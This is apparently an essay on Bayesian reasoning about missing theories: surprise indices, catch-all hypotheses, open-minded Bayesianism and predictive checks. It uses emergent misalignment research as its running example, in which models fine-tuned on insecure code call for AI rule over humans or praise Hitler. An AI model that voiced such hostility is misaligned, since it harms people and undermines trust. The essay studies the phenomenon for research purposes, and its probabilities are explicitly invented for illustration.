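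Both measures depend on how the researchers sort the answers, which is a problem. Suppose they divide the other answers into 1,000 equally likely kinds, such as advice on cooking or remarks about history. A typical outcome now has a probability of about one in a thousand. The index for the call for AI rule falls from 93 to 0.1, and Good's version falls from 6.5 bits to −3.4 bits. The model's answer now counts as less surprising than average, even though the model and the theories are the same.

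One can reasonably object that nobody would sort the answers like that, since all 1,000 kinds are harmless and the call for AI rule isn't. But this objection relies on a judgment about which differences matter, which the formula doesn't supply. Baras and Na'aman summarize a related condition proposed by the philosopher George Schlesinger, that a surprising event must belong to an improbable kind as well as being improbable in its details. Applying this condition also requires choosing the kinds first.

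Even with a good classification, a high index can be bad luck, because W's 2% event will sometimes happen even if W is true.

### Horwich: some alternative must make the result likely

Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with a coin that lands heads 92 times in a row. If the coin is fair, this exact sequence is as probable as any jumbled sequence of the same length. Both have a surprisal of 92 bits and, if the outcomes are exact sequences, a Weaver index of 1. Yet most people would be surprised enough by the 92 heads to stop betting, and would not be surprised by the jumbled sequence.

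The philosopher Paul Horwich observes in *Probability and Evidence* (2016, first published in 1982) that surprise doesn't require an active expectation, since the explosion of the moon would surprise people who had never thought about it. According to Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)* (2012), Horwich also requires a surprising event to be more probable under some alternative background assumptions that are not extremely improbable themselves.

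The 92 heads meet this condition. Suppose the prior probability of a two-headed coin was one in a million. Such a coin makes the run certain, so after the run the odds in its favor are about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. One could also imagine a machine that forces the coin to produce exactly the jumbled sequence, but nobody had reason to believe in a machine set to that sequence rather than to one of the countless others. Its prior is so small that it cancels the advantage of making the outcome certain.

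Some philosophers reject this account. Harker argues that it misses important features of surprise. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* defends Guildenstern's suggestion that the run is not surprising, since each throw was as likely to come down heads as tails. Still, the results that meet Horwich's condition matter to researchers, because they are improbable and a better theory might explain them.

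The condition correctly classifies emergent misalignment as surprising once somebody has stated the persona theory, which was not absurd beforehand and made villain-like behavior fairly likely (0.3 in the invented numbers). A bread recipe does not count as surprising under the same condition.

But a group that has only L and W has no hypothesis that makes the result likely. If Horwich's condition requires an alternative the group has already stated, the result fails the condition just when the group most needs a warning. If the alternative only has to exist, the result was surprising all along, but the group could not have known this without first finding the theory. Horwich's condition therefore explains well why some improbable results deserve a search for a new theory, but it is much less useful for deciding when to begin that search.

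Horwich refers to background assumptions in general, so the group may already have a more mundane alternative. Evans first suspected that the model was broken, which was quite plausible and would have made strange answers more likely. That possibility alone made the result surprising under Horwich's condition, so meeting the condition doesn't show that the missing explanation is a new theory of training.

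### Surprise as a judgment of importance

Baras and Na'aman think all these accounts make the mistake of explaining surprise entirely in terms of probabilities, beliefs and expectations. In their view, a fact is surprising to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to the person concerned. That significance can be personal, moral, aesthetic or scientific.

The survey of AI safety researchers is weaker evidence of a low P(E) than it first appears. Respondents may have given the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans high ratings because they thought them less probable than the other items on the list, or because praise for Hitler is morally shocking and safety researchers have particular reason to care about a model that is hostile to humans. Asking them for probabilities would have avoided this problem.

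Baras and Na'aman also point out that questionnaires about surprise often don't make clear whether they are asking how surprised people *would* be or *should* be. Only the second bears directly on whether a set of theories is adequate.

### Noise and ignorance

Most of the measures so far give a score to one observation at a time. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object to this with the example of a dartboard on which a dart is equally likely to land anywhere. Each outcome is improbable, yet the process is fully understood and there is nothing more to learn from watching it.

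If the dartboard is divided into 100 equal regions, each throw has a Shannon surprise of 6.6 bits, almost the same as the model's call for AI rule. A machine that steps through the same regions in a fixed order, unknown to the observer, also scores 6.6 bits on its first throw. The machine's score comes from the observer's ignorance and will fall to zero once the observer works out the order, but the dartboard's score comes from noise and will stay at 6.6 bits. The observer can't tell from a single throw which of the two they are facing.

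The criticism that surprise measures confuse noise with ignorance is fair for Shannon surprise but less so for Bayesian surprise. An observer who already knows that the dartboard is random will not change their beliefs after a throw, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi make a similar point about a shower of randomly colored pixels, which keeps triggering simple detectors but soon stops being surprising. Wang and colleagues object that Bayesian surprise grows "stubborn" as data accumulate. They cite the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. A single such observation would hardly have shifted beliefs built on many earlier particles, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small.

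Their alternative looks at how new observations change the mutual information between a system's inputs and its outputs. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y) is the entropy of the output, meaning its average Shannon surprise, and H(y | x) is the entropy that remains once the input is known.

The controls for emergent misalignment show why mutual information is useful. Here the input is the training data, which is insecure or secure code with equal probability, and the output is whether an answer is misaligned. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions 20% of the time. If we treat the secure-code model's rate as zero, the overall rate is 10%. Knowing the training data then reduces the entropy from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, so the mutual information is 0.11 bits per answer.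 If both models had given misaligned answers 10% of the time, the mutual information would have been zero. But a misaligned answer would have had the same Shannon surprise in both cases, 3.3 bits, for someone who didn't know which model gave it.

Comparing the models over many samples showed that the misalignment depended on the training data and wasn't just random variation in what models write. No score for a single strange answer could have shown this. The comparison didn't show that a theory was missing, because W also predicts that training data will affect behavior.

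## The catch-all hypothesis and the theories drawn from it

The comparison of secure and insecure code couldn't show that a theory was missing, because nothing in the hypothesis set stood for a missing theory. A reasoner can change this by adding a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the stated theories is true. In the invented example, the catch-all is the claim that theory L (fine-tuning changes only what the data cover) and theory W (fine-tuning also weakens refusals) are both false. Kokotajlo's list of goals that a future AI system might acquire also ends with a catch-all category, "other".

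With a catch-all on the list, one of the entries has to be true, so the probabilities can add up to 1 without assuming that the stated theories cover everything. But Bayes' rule requires a prior and a likelihood for every entry, and it is hard to know how to set either for a theory nobody has stated.

### Barnard's objection to Savage

In a classic argument between two statisticians, Barnard (1962, *The “catch-all” factor*) told Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

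Savage agreed that people can't list everything, but he thought they could always complete the list by adding "something else" at the bottom. He admitted that the probability of a result under "something else" would be particularly vague. He thought "something else" is usually very improbable, and that the method works as long as people can tell themselves so in good faith. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Anyone who asks for it assumes that californium melts, though it might turn straight into gas or behave like glass. Bayes' rule still gives a distribution for the melting point, conditional on there being one, without any numbers for "something else".

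Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". Nobody knows, because a hypothesis has to be well defined before anyone can work out what it predicts.

Dennis Lindley took Savage's side. He held that a posterior describes only the hypotheses suggested so far, and that people can add a new one if they think of it tomorrow. Another participant, Bartlett, objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then go from zero one day to positive the next. Lindley replied that he had kept back a small probability, ε, for such hypotheses all along, and that he didn't care how large it was as long as it wasn't 1.

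Barnard answered that people can't compare probabilities that are conditional on different lists. Experiments on two pennies, each with a different list of alternatives, might both give a probability of one third that the penny is unbiased, yet someone could reasonably act differently in the two cases. E. S. Pearson, also present, joked that people should start by knowing that their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer. The same problem arises with theories of training. A group that lists only L and W gives W a probability of 0.95 after the model's call for AI rule, while a group with a good third theory may give W only 0.18. Both calculations are correct, but anyone who saw only the two figures would think the groups disagreed about the evidence.

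Savage's method works well where his condition holds, as when a chemist says in good faith that a metal probably melts. It is harder to say in good faith that the list of theories of training is probably complete, because the results on emergent misalignment surprised AI safety researchers so much.

### Shimony and Earman

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of a theory of scientific inference, to represent scientists' openness to hypotheses nobody had thought of yet. But he didn't want to assign it a numerical probability. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) quotes his recommendation that investigators mark out a limited area for each investigation and calculate probabilities only within it. Lindley had said much the same.

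In John Earman's 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*, a newly stated theory is "shaved off" the catch-all and takes some of its probability. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.1 and the theories L and W have 0.45 each. A third theory might take half of the 0.1, leaving the catch-all with 0.05 and L and W unchanged.

*A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) discusses two of Earman's objections to shaving. The first is that the catch-all's probability runs low. If every new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth starts with a probability of about 0.0001 and would have to predict the evidence about 4,600 times better than W to become as probable as W. The second is that shaving leaves the probabilities of the old theories unchanged, even though a new theory sometimes makes them much less credible, as special relativity did to the theories of Lorentz and Abraham.

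### No basis for a prior

Before testing a theory, scientists often judge its plausibility by its simplicity, scope and fit with other knowledge. Romanovskiy argues that nobody can do this for the catch-all. He compares it to a container of names. We don't know how big the container is or how many names it holds, and even if we knew the names, we wouldn't know what the theories they refer to claimed.

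The philosopher Patrick Maher thought people could nevertheless have opinions about future theories. For example, someone might think it unlikely that the next theory in a field will be simpler than all the existing ones, and might be willing to bet on whether it will be true. This is plausible for the next theory, but Romanovskiy doubts that anyone has such opinions about the seventh theory from now. A person could also always decline the bet.

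Leaving out the catch-all in practice gives it a probability of zero, and researchers who are already asking whether they have missed a theory have no good reason to do that. Michael Strevens argues against leaving it out because a reasoner whose stated theories have probabilities that add up to 1 ought to accept a bet at terrible odds that no plausible new theory will turn up. Romanovskiy replies that offering the bet makes the person think of the catch-all, so it doesn't show that they should have had it in mind beforehand. That reply is fair for someone who is choosing a restaurant and hasn't wondered whether the list is complete, but it doesn't help researchers who have already thought of the catch-all.

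### No basis for a likelihood

The catch-all's likelihood is harder to estimate. The catch-all covers every theory that nobody has stated, so its likelihood is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by how probable each theory is if L and W are both false. Researchers don't have the theories or the weights. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called this likelihood utterly intractable.

Suppose the priors are again 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and E is the model's remark that AIs should rule humans. The likelihood of E is still 0.001 under L and 0.02 under W.

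| Likelihood of E under the catch-all | Posterior of L | Posterior of W | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.942 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.861 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.463 | 0.514 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.841 |

The catch-all's posterior probability ranges from 1% to 84%, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one row to another. The posterior also depends on the prior. With a likelihood of 0.1, it is about 9% if the catch-all starts at 1% and about 90% if it starts at 50%.

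In the second row, the catch-all loses a little probability even though E is a very surprising result. L and W together gave E an average probability of 0.0105, and the catch-all gave it slightly less, 0.01. A result that every stated theory predicted badly is evidence for a missing theory only if the missing theories, taken together, would have predicted it better.

Trying to make the catch-all neutral, by supposing that it makes some odd generalization certain and every kind equally likely, runs into the same problem as the broad theory of odd generalization, because nobody knows how to count the kinds. The catch-all's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 if there are 50 kinds, and to 0.68 if there are 5.

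Strevens considered and quickly dismissed another simple rule, which sets the catch-all's likelihood equal to the average of the stated theories' likelihoods. In the example this average is 0.0105, so the catch-all stays at 0.1. If the rule always weights the average by the theories' current probabilities, the catch-all will stay at 0.1 after every result, however badly the stated theories do. Romanovskiy adds that a new theory may have a very different likelihood from the old average. Special relativity, for instance, made it certain that the speed of light in a vacuum is the same for every observer in uniform motion, which earlier theories had not done.

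Some catch-alls have a known likelihood. If the only stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the probability of a positive test under the catch-all is the test's false positive rate. Manufacturers can measure this rate by testing many people who aren't pregnant. Romanovskiy contrasts this case with the Standard Model of particle physics, where nobody can say how probable a given particle decay would be if the model were false. Theories of training are more like the Standard Model. Researchers can fine-tune many models, but they can't sample worlds in which L and W are both false and count how often a model calls for AI rule.

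### Estimating the catch-all from experience

Kyle Stanford's work on the history of science may offer a basis for the catch-all's prior. He argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of better theories than the ones they had, and that this is probably still happening. If so, the catch-all should have a high prior, at least for fundamental theories. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose something similar for individuals, with a model in which a person sets the catch-all's probability by how often they have failed to think of something in the past.

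Romanovskiy accepts this for fundamental physics but is less convinced about narrower questions. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether syphilis existed in Europe before the 15th-century outbreak or came from the Americas. They know a great deal about the disease, and the failures of old theories of matter are little evidence about whether the list of possible origins is complete. The choice of comparison cases is also a problem for theories of training. Someone who compares them with fundamental physics will give the catch-all a much higher prior than someone who compares them with a mature branch of engineering.

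It is hard to estimate a likelihood from the historical record. People usually propose a new theory because it explains a result that puzzled them, so the successful theories in the record nearly all gave high probabilities to the results that prompted them. We can't infer from this how probable such a result was on average across all the theories nobody had stated.

The no-alternatives argument instead relies on failed searches. If capable people have looked hard for rivals to a theory and found none, there may be few good rivals to find, so the catch-all should lose probability. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave this argument a Bayesian form in 2015.

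The strength of the argument depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good rival exists. If a serious search would miss an existing rival 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 29%. If a cursory search would miss one 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to 49%. A group that has written down L and W and never looked for a third theory therefore gets almost no reassurance from not having one.

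### Including every theory from the start

Solomonoff's universal class, which contains every hypothesis a computer could express, would make the catch-all unnecessary as long as the truth is computable. Each hypothesis is a program, and its prior probability halves with every extra bit in the program, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than a rival starts out about a million times less probable.

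No computer can carry out the full calculation, and the prior depends on the programming language. A theory that is short in one language may be long in another, and the choice of language can matter a lot when there are only a few results. The class also wouldn't give researchers an explanation in terms they could use. The best program for predicting a model's answers might contain no terms for goals or personas, and researchers would still have to work out what the program implied about them.

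A smaller version of this idea uses a general theory to generate specific ones. For instance, a group might believe that fine-tuning always shifts a model toward some persona, without listing all the personas. It could then give probabilities to specific theories before anyone had stated them. Romanovskiy discusses such a proposal by Leah Henderson and her colleagues and stresses its main limitation, which they acknowledge. The hierarchy of theories has to be known in advance and stay fixed during the investigation. In the persona example, the method would help a group that had missed the right persona, but not one that was wrong to believe fine-tuning always shifts a model toward a persona.

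### A hypothesis that doesn't have to add up

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has asked how anyone can use "I don't have a good hypothesis" as a hypothesis if it makes no predictions. One answer is a "Socratic hypothesis", whose probabilities don't have to add up to 1. For example, it could give the same small probability, ε, to every real number that an experiment might produce. No ordinary hypothesis can do this, because there are infinitely many such numbers and their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

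This gives the reasoner a figure to compare with the stated theories' predictions. Suppose the Socratic hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.1 and gives a probability of 0.05 to anything that happens. If the researchers sort the model's answers into calls for AI rule and everything else, the hypothesis works well as an alarm here, because a call for AI rule raises its weight to 0.35 and a harmless answer lowers it to less than 0.01.

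But like Weaver's surprise index, this alarm depends on how the researchers sort the answers. If they divide the harmless ones into 1,000 equally likely kinds, a single ordinary piece of cooking advice raises the Socratic hypothesis's weight from 0.1 to about 0.85, because that hypothesis still assigns 0.05 to each kind. The researchers also have to choose ε. And because the Socratic hypothesis's predictions don't add up to 1, it isn't an ordinary probabilistic hypothesis, so its weight isn't the probability that a theory is missing.

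### Leaving the numbers open

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn take a different approach, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all a prior and a likelihood but leave both unspecified. Romanovskiy prefers this to the other proposals because it doesn't require numbers that nobody has.

Call the catch-all's prior τ and its likelihood x. The value of τ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Each stated theory gets the prior it would have had without a catch-all, multiplied by 1 − τ. In the invented example, L and W get 0.5 × (1 − τ) each. The total probability of E is then

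P(E) = (1 − τ) × 0.0105 + τ × x

We can't calculate this without τ and x, so we can't calculate the posterior of W either. But the ratio of W's posterior to L's doesn't depend on τ or x, because both posteriors contain the factor 1 − τ and have P(E) in the denominator. These cancel, so W is still twenty times as probable as L.

When somebody states a new theory, the reasoner divides τ into two parts. One part becomes the prior of the new theory, and the other becomes the prior of a smaller catch-all, which again has no definite value. The new theory has a definite likelihood, so the reasoner can compare it with the old ones:

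P(new | E) / P(old | E) = [P(E | new) × P(new)] / [P(E | old) × P(old)]

This answers Earman's complaints reasonably well. The catch-all doesn't run low on probability, because it never had a definite amount to use up. The old theories can also lose much of their probability to the new one, because the reasoner reconsiders all the evidence with the new theory on the list.

### The food inspector

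Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the rule with a food safety inspector who uses test strips to check a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She considers two theories. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive.

This result has probability 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, if it is careless. If the two theories started out equally probable, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. A standard Bayesian with only these two theories would be almost certain that the kitchen was careless, even though a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits.

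The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that the strips are contaminated and would test positive on anything, which makes five positives certain. If she gives all three theories equal priors, the five positives favor contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by 1 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 3,125 to 1.

| Theory | Likelihood of five positives | Posterior if only two theories are listed | Posterior if all three are listed |
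|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000003 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Careless kitchen | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | not listed | 0.9997 |

The same five test results strongly support the careless-kitchen hypothesis in the first column and count heavily against it in the second.

The odds of 3,125 to 1 depend on equal priors, which favor the contaminated-strip hypothesis. If contaminated strips were a thousand times less common than careless kitchens, the odds would be only about 3 to 1. The inspector could in principle look up how often strips are contaminated, but researchers who propose a theory of training after a surprising result have no such record.

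The ratio also doesn't show that contaminated strips are probable in absolute terms. Romanovskiy points out that a theory can be much more probable than its rivals while all of them remain very improbable. The swabs used to collect samples might be contaminated instead, or somebody in the kitchen might be tampering with the dishes. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives only conditional beliefs. Richard Bradley, another philosopher, doesn't use a catch-all in the same example. He uses different priors, introduces the third theory after two dishes, and finds it 20 times as probable as the careless kitchen. His method gives each theory a number, but Romanovskiy notes that Bradley himself treats these numbers only as measures of the theories' relative plausibility.

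The inspector's new theory is about her equipment, so it leaves open whether the kitchen is careful. Similarly, Evans at first suspected that emergent misalignment appeared because heavy fine-tuning had broken the model. The rule for drawing a theory from the catch-all is the same for a fault in the experiment as for a new theory of training.

### The problem of old evidence

The inspector thought of contaminated strips only after seeing the five positives. This raises what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour identified in 1980. The standard example is the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which seems obviously to support general relativity. But once somebody is certain of a result, its probability is 1, and it is also 1 given any theory. Bayes' rule then becomes

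P(T | E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

Evidence cannot raise the probability of a theory nobody has stated, because such a theory either has no probability or has a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can change.

Wenmackers and Romeijn deal with both problems by giving the new theory a prior as if the evidence had not yet arrived. The inspector asks what prior she would have given to contaminated strips before she ordered any food, then applies Bayes' rule to all three theories using the test results. The old evidence now supports the new theory in the ordinary way. The procedure is reasonable, but she has to choose that earlier prior when she already knows the test results.

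Daniel Garber gave another answer in 1983. He argued that scientists in this position do learn something new, namely that the theory entails the old evidence. This describes Einstein's discovery well, but it doesn't help with the earlier step of adding general relativity to the list.

Neither answer settles how much credit a theory deserves when someone designed it to fit the result, and that question is still open for the theories of emergent misalignment.

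### Reverse Bayesianism

Open-minded Bayesianism keeps the ratios among the old theories fixed when a new one arrives. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had proposed this as a rule in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible claims, each with some probability, and P₊ stands for the probabilities after the reasoner has thought of something new, then

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

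The idea behind it, which ordinary Bayesian updating also follows, is that people shouldn't change beliefs that the new information doesn't affect.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't generally require this. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody mentions that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less probable relative to friendship, and this change isn't irrational.

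Their second type of example divides up old possibilities without adding any beyond them. Someone is wondering whether the cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and then realizes that films also differ in how difficult their language is. Because they think the owner prefers simple things and thrillers tend to use simple language, a thriller now seems more likely. Every film they can imagine is still a thriller or a comedy, but the ratio of the two probabilities has changed.

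Defenders of the rule could say that in these cases the person first thinks of the new possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial, because there is no separate event from which the person could have learned anything. They allow that the rule may be right in the limited setting that Wenmackers and Romeijn consider, where the theories exclude one another.

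The invented example shows how both sides can be right. Adding the third theory, with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.4 for the result E, leaves W twenty times as probable as L. But the researchers also want to predict whether another model with the same fine-tuning will give a hostile answer or a harmless one. Suppose that, under each theory, a hostile answer from the second model is as probable as E was. The odds in favor of a harmless answer are then about 51 to 1 with only L and W on the list, and about 2 to 1 once the third theory is added. Reverse Bayesianism would therefore hold for the two theories but fail for the two answers.

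The rule might even fail for L and W. Suppose the third theory is that refusing harmful requests is just one habit of the helpful character that the model plays. A researcher who takes this theory seriously might decide that refusals are unlikely to weaken on their own, and lower W's probability relative to L's before seeing more data. Steele and Stefánsson think this can happen whenever a new idea changes how a person understands the old ones. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a new idea affects and those it doesn't.

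Romanovskiy agrees that the rule has exceptions but thinks it is still useful as part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. It is probably a good default for researchers. If they want to change the ratio between the probabilities of two old theories, they should be able to say what about the new theory justifies the change.

### Can ordinary Bayesianism cope?

De Canson thinks none of these revisions is necessary. Her opponents argue that ordinary Bayesianism needs a catch-all to make room for new theories, and that nobody can sensibly give a catch-all a probability. She accepts the need for a catch-all, but argues that people can know useful things about it without knowing what it contains.

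In her main example, a person receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry collections. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the book is quite likely to be something else, and the recipient can reasonably believe this without being able to say what. Similarly, physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors had to abandon can be confident that the true theory is not among the current ones.

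De Canson also argues that stated theories can be just as hard to assess as the catch-all. If a physicist tells a layperson that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, the layperson understands neither any better than "other". Avoiding every hypothesis whose probability is hard to estimate would mean giving up much of what people use Bayesian methods for.

In her view, thinking of a new theory means dividing a possibility that was already on the list. The book's recipient already had "something else" in mind, and when they hear about short stories, they can divide it into short stories and the rest. The range of possibilities stays the same, but the person becomes better at telling them apart.

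Steele and Stefánsson had doubted that this makes sense from the person's own point of view. To understand "everything else", a person would seem to need some grasp of all the possibilities, including the ones they can't describe. But Steele and Stefánsson admit that this argument may prove too much, since people have beliefs about many things they can't describe precisely. They still object that rationality doesn't obviously require everyone to have a catch-all.

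De Canson's argument is persuasive about the catch-all's overall probability. Someone who knows how often fine-tuned models have surprised researchers has some reason to think a theory is missing, just as the recipient has some reason to expect an unusual book. The argument is less persuasive about the likelihood. The friend's taste in literature doesn't show how heavy the parcel would be if it contained neither a novel nor poetry, and a record of past surprises doesn't show how probable a call for AI rule would be if L and W were both false. In the earlier table, that likelihood alone moved the catch-all's probability from 1% to 84%.

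Even if researchers could settle all of these numbers, they would still need to decide when to look for a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their model doesn't cover this decision. They expect researchers to start looking typically after a result that was very unlikely under every stated theory, when other possible results would have been more likely. The inspector's five positives fit this description, since four or five clean dishes would have been far more probable if the kitchen was careful. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that a score for how well the stated theories predict the data could provide a principled basis for the decision, but they don't supply one.

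## Testing whether every listed theory is wrong

Statisticians have developed the kind of scores that Wenmackers and Romeijn had in mind. These scores compare the data with the listed theories' predictions, and a bad score is a sign of misspecification, meaning that no theory on the list is true. They avoid the main difficulty with the catch-all hypothesis because they don't need a prior or likelihood for it. However, each listed theory must give every possible result a probability, and the scores are easy to misread when all the data come from one trained model.

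### Closed and open lists

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished several situations in which people compare statistical models. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the usual definitions. In the closed case, one of the listed models is true, although nobody knows which. In the open case, the researchers know that the true model isn't on the list but can't write it down, perhaps because they lack the time or the expertise. There is also a "complete" case, in which the researchers have a fuller model in mind but use the listed ones because they are easier to work with. (As *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes, people don't entirely agree on the definitions of the complete and open cases.)

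Theories of training probably belong to the open case, since few researchers would claim that theory L (fine-tuning changes only what the data cover), theory W (it also weakens refusals) or any of their rivals is exactly true. Following Bernardo and Smith, Gutiérrez-Peña (2022) holds in *Model selection as point estimation* that assigning probabilities to models makes no sense outside the closed case. We can still give W a probability of 0.95 *if either L or W is true*, but this is of little use to someone who is sure that neither is.

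A group can treat its list of theories as closed because it believes the list is complete, even if the list is misspecified, meaning that every theory on it is wrong.

### Where belief settles when the truth is missing

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the true theory is not on the list, the posterior ends up, under certain conditions, within a limited set of the listed theories as data accumulate. Later work, including Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, identifies these as the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, the same measure of distance that Bayesian surprise uses. Belief therefore settles on the listed theory closest to the truth, even if that theory is far from it.

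Suppose a process succeeds half the time, but the list contains only two theories, that the success rate is 0.1 and that it is 0.2. Twenty trials produce 10 successes. Each success is twice as probable under 0.2 as under 0.1, and each failure is 0.8/0.9 times as probable, so the likelihood ratio is

(0.2 / 0.1)¹⁰ × (0.8 / 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 315

If the two theories started out equally probable, the theory that the rate is 0.2 now has a probability of 0.997. But if the rate were 0.2, the probability of 10 or more successes would be only 0.0026.

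The rate of 0.1 is 0.74 bits per trial from the true rate of 0.5, and the rate of 0.2 is 0.32 bits per trial from it. The difference is 0.415 bits, so after *n* trials the odds in favor of 0.2 over 0.1 are typically around 2 to the power of 0.415*n*. The table shows what happens if exactly half the trials succeed.

| Trials | Odds for 0.2 over 0.1 | Chance of at least this many successes if the rate is 0.2 |
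|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 to 1 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 315 to 1 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | about 3 trillion to 1 | about 2 in 100 billion |

As with W in the invented example, more data make the reasoner more confident in 0.2 while also making it clearer that 0.2 is wrong.

Whether the closest theory is good enough depends on what it is used for. A theory that puts the rate at 0.2 gives the right answer about whether the rate is above 15%, but its prediction of the number of successes in the next hundred trials will be off by about 30.

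Berk also showed that belief need not settle. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the listed rates are 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally far from it. Each success multiplies the odds for 0.8 by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. After 100 trials, 55 successes and 45 failures would be ordinary, but they would favor 0.8 by 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1. The favored rate can keep switching between 0.8 and 0.2 indefinitely.

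Yao and colleagues recommend a different way of combining models in the open case, called stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best at predicting data points left out of the fitting. With listed rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and equal numbers of successes and failures, stacking gives each theory a weight of one half, and the combined forecast is the correct 0.5. If the listed rates are 0.1 and 0.2 instead, no weights can raise the forecast above 0.2.

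*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies stacking to a method in which a language model writes the candidate models. There is no reason to expect these candidates to include the true model, yet the usual Bayesian weights can concentrate on a single wrong one. Stacking can improve the predictions, but somebody still has to notice that a theory is missing.

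### The prior predictive check

Bayes' rule uses P(E), the total probability of the evidence, only as a divisor. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), the statistician George Box gave it a job of its own. The joint probability of a theory and a result splits into two factors:

P(T and E) = P(T | E) × P(E)

Box used the first factor, the posterior, for estimation and the second for criticism, which means asking whether the whole set-up is believable given the data. The resulting prior predictive check has four steps.

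1. Choose a test statistic, a number that summarizes the data, such as the number of successes in 20 trials.
2. Pick a theory at random according to the prior probabilities, and simulate a data set from it.
3. Repeat this many times to see what values the list as a whole led the researchers to expect.
4. Find the fraction of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one. This fraction is the p-value.

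In the example, half the simulated data sets come from each theory. Data sets from the theory with a rate of 0.1 almost never contain 10 successes, so the p-value is about half of 0.0026, or 0.0013. No choice of priors for these two theories could raise the p-value above 0.0026, so the problem is the list of theories rather than the priors.

In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) considered it appropriate to use the posterior only if this check had first failed to discredit the model. Under their rule, nobody would have reported a probability of 0.997 for the rate of 0.2.

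A list can also fail the check when it includes the true theory but gives it a very low prior. Suppose the list includes a rate of 0.5 with a prior of 0.001, and the other two theories share the rest equally. The p-value is still only 0.0019. This list doesn't need a new theory, because ordinary updating will shift probability to the true one. The 10 successes raise the probability that the rate is 0.5 to about 0.15, and another 10 successes in 20 trials raise it to 0.94.

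### The posterior predictive check

The posterior predictive check separates these two cases by testing the list after updating. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, trace the idea to a 1967 paper by Guttman and its formal definition to Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. (Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that several journals rejected the 1996 paper before one published it.)

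The steps are the same as in Box's check, except that the researchers pick theories according to their posterior probabilities. The simulated data sets then show what could happen if someone ran the experiment again tomorrow and the updated beliefs were right. The p-value is

Σ P(T | data) × P(a new data set at least as extreme as the real one | T)

After 40 trials with 20 successes, reweighting has fixed the list that includes 0.5, which now passes easily with a p-value of about 0.53. The list with only 0.1 and 0.2 fails, with a p-value of about 2 in 100,000, and reweighting can't fix it.

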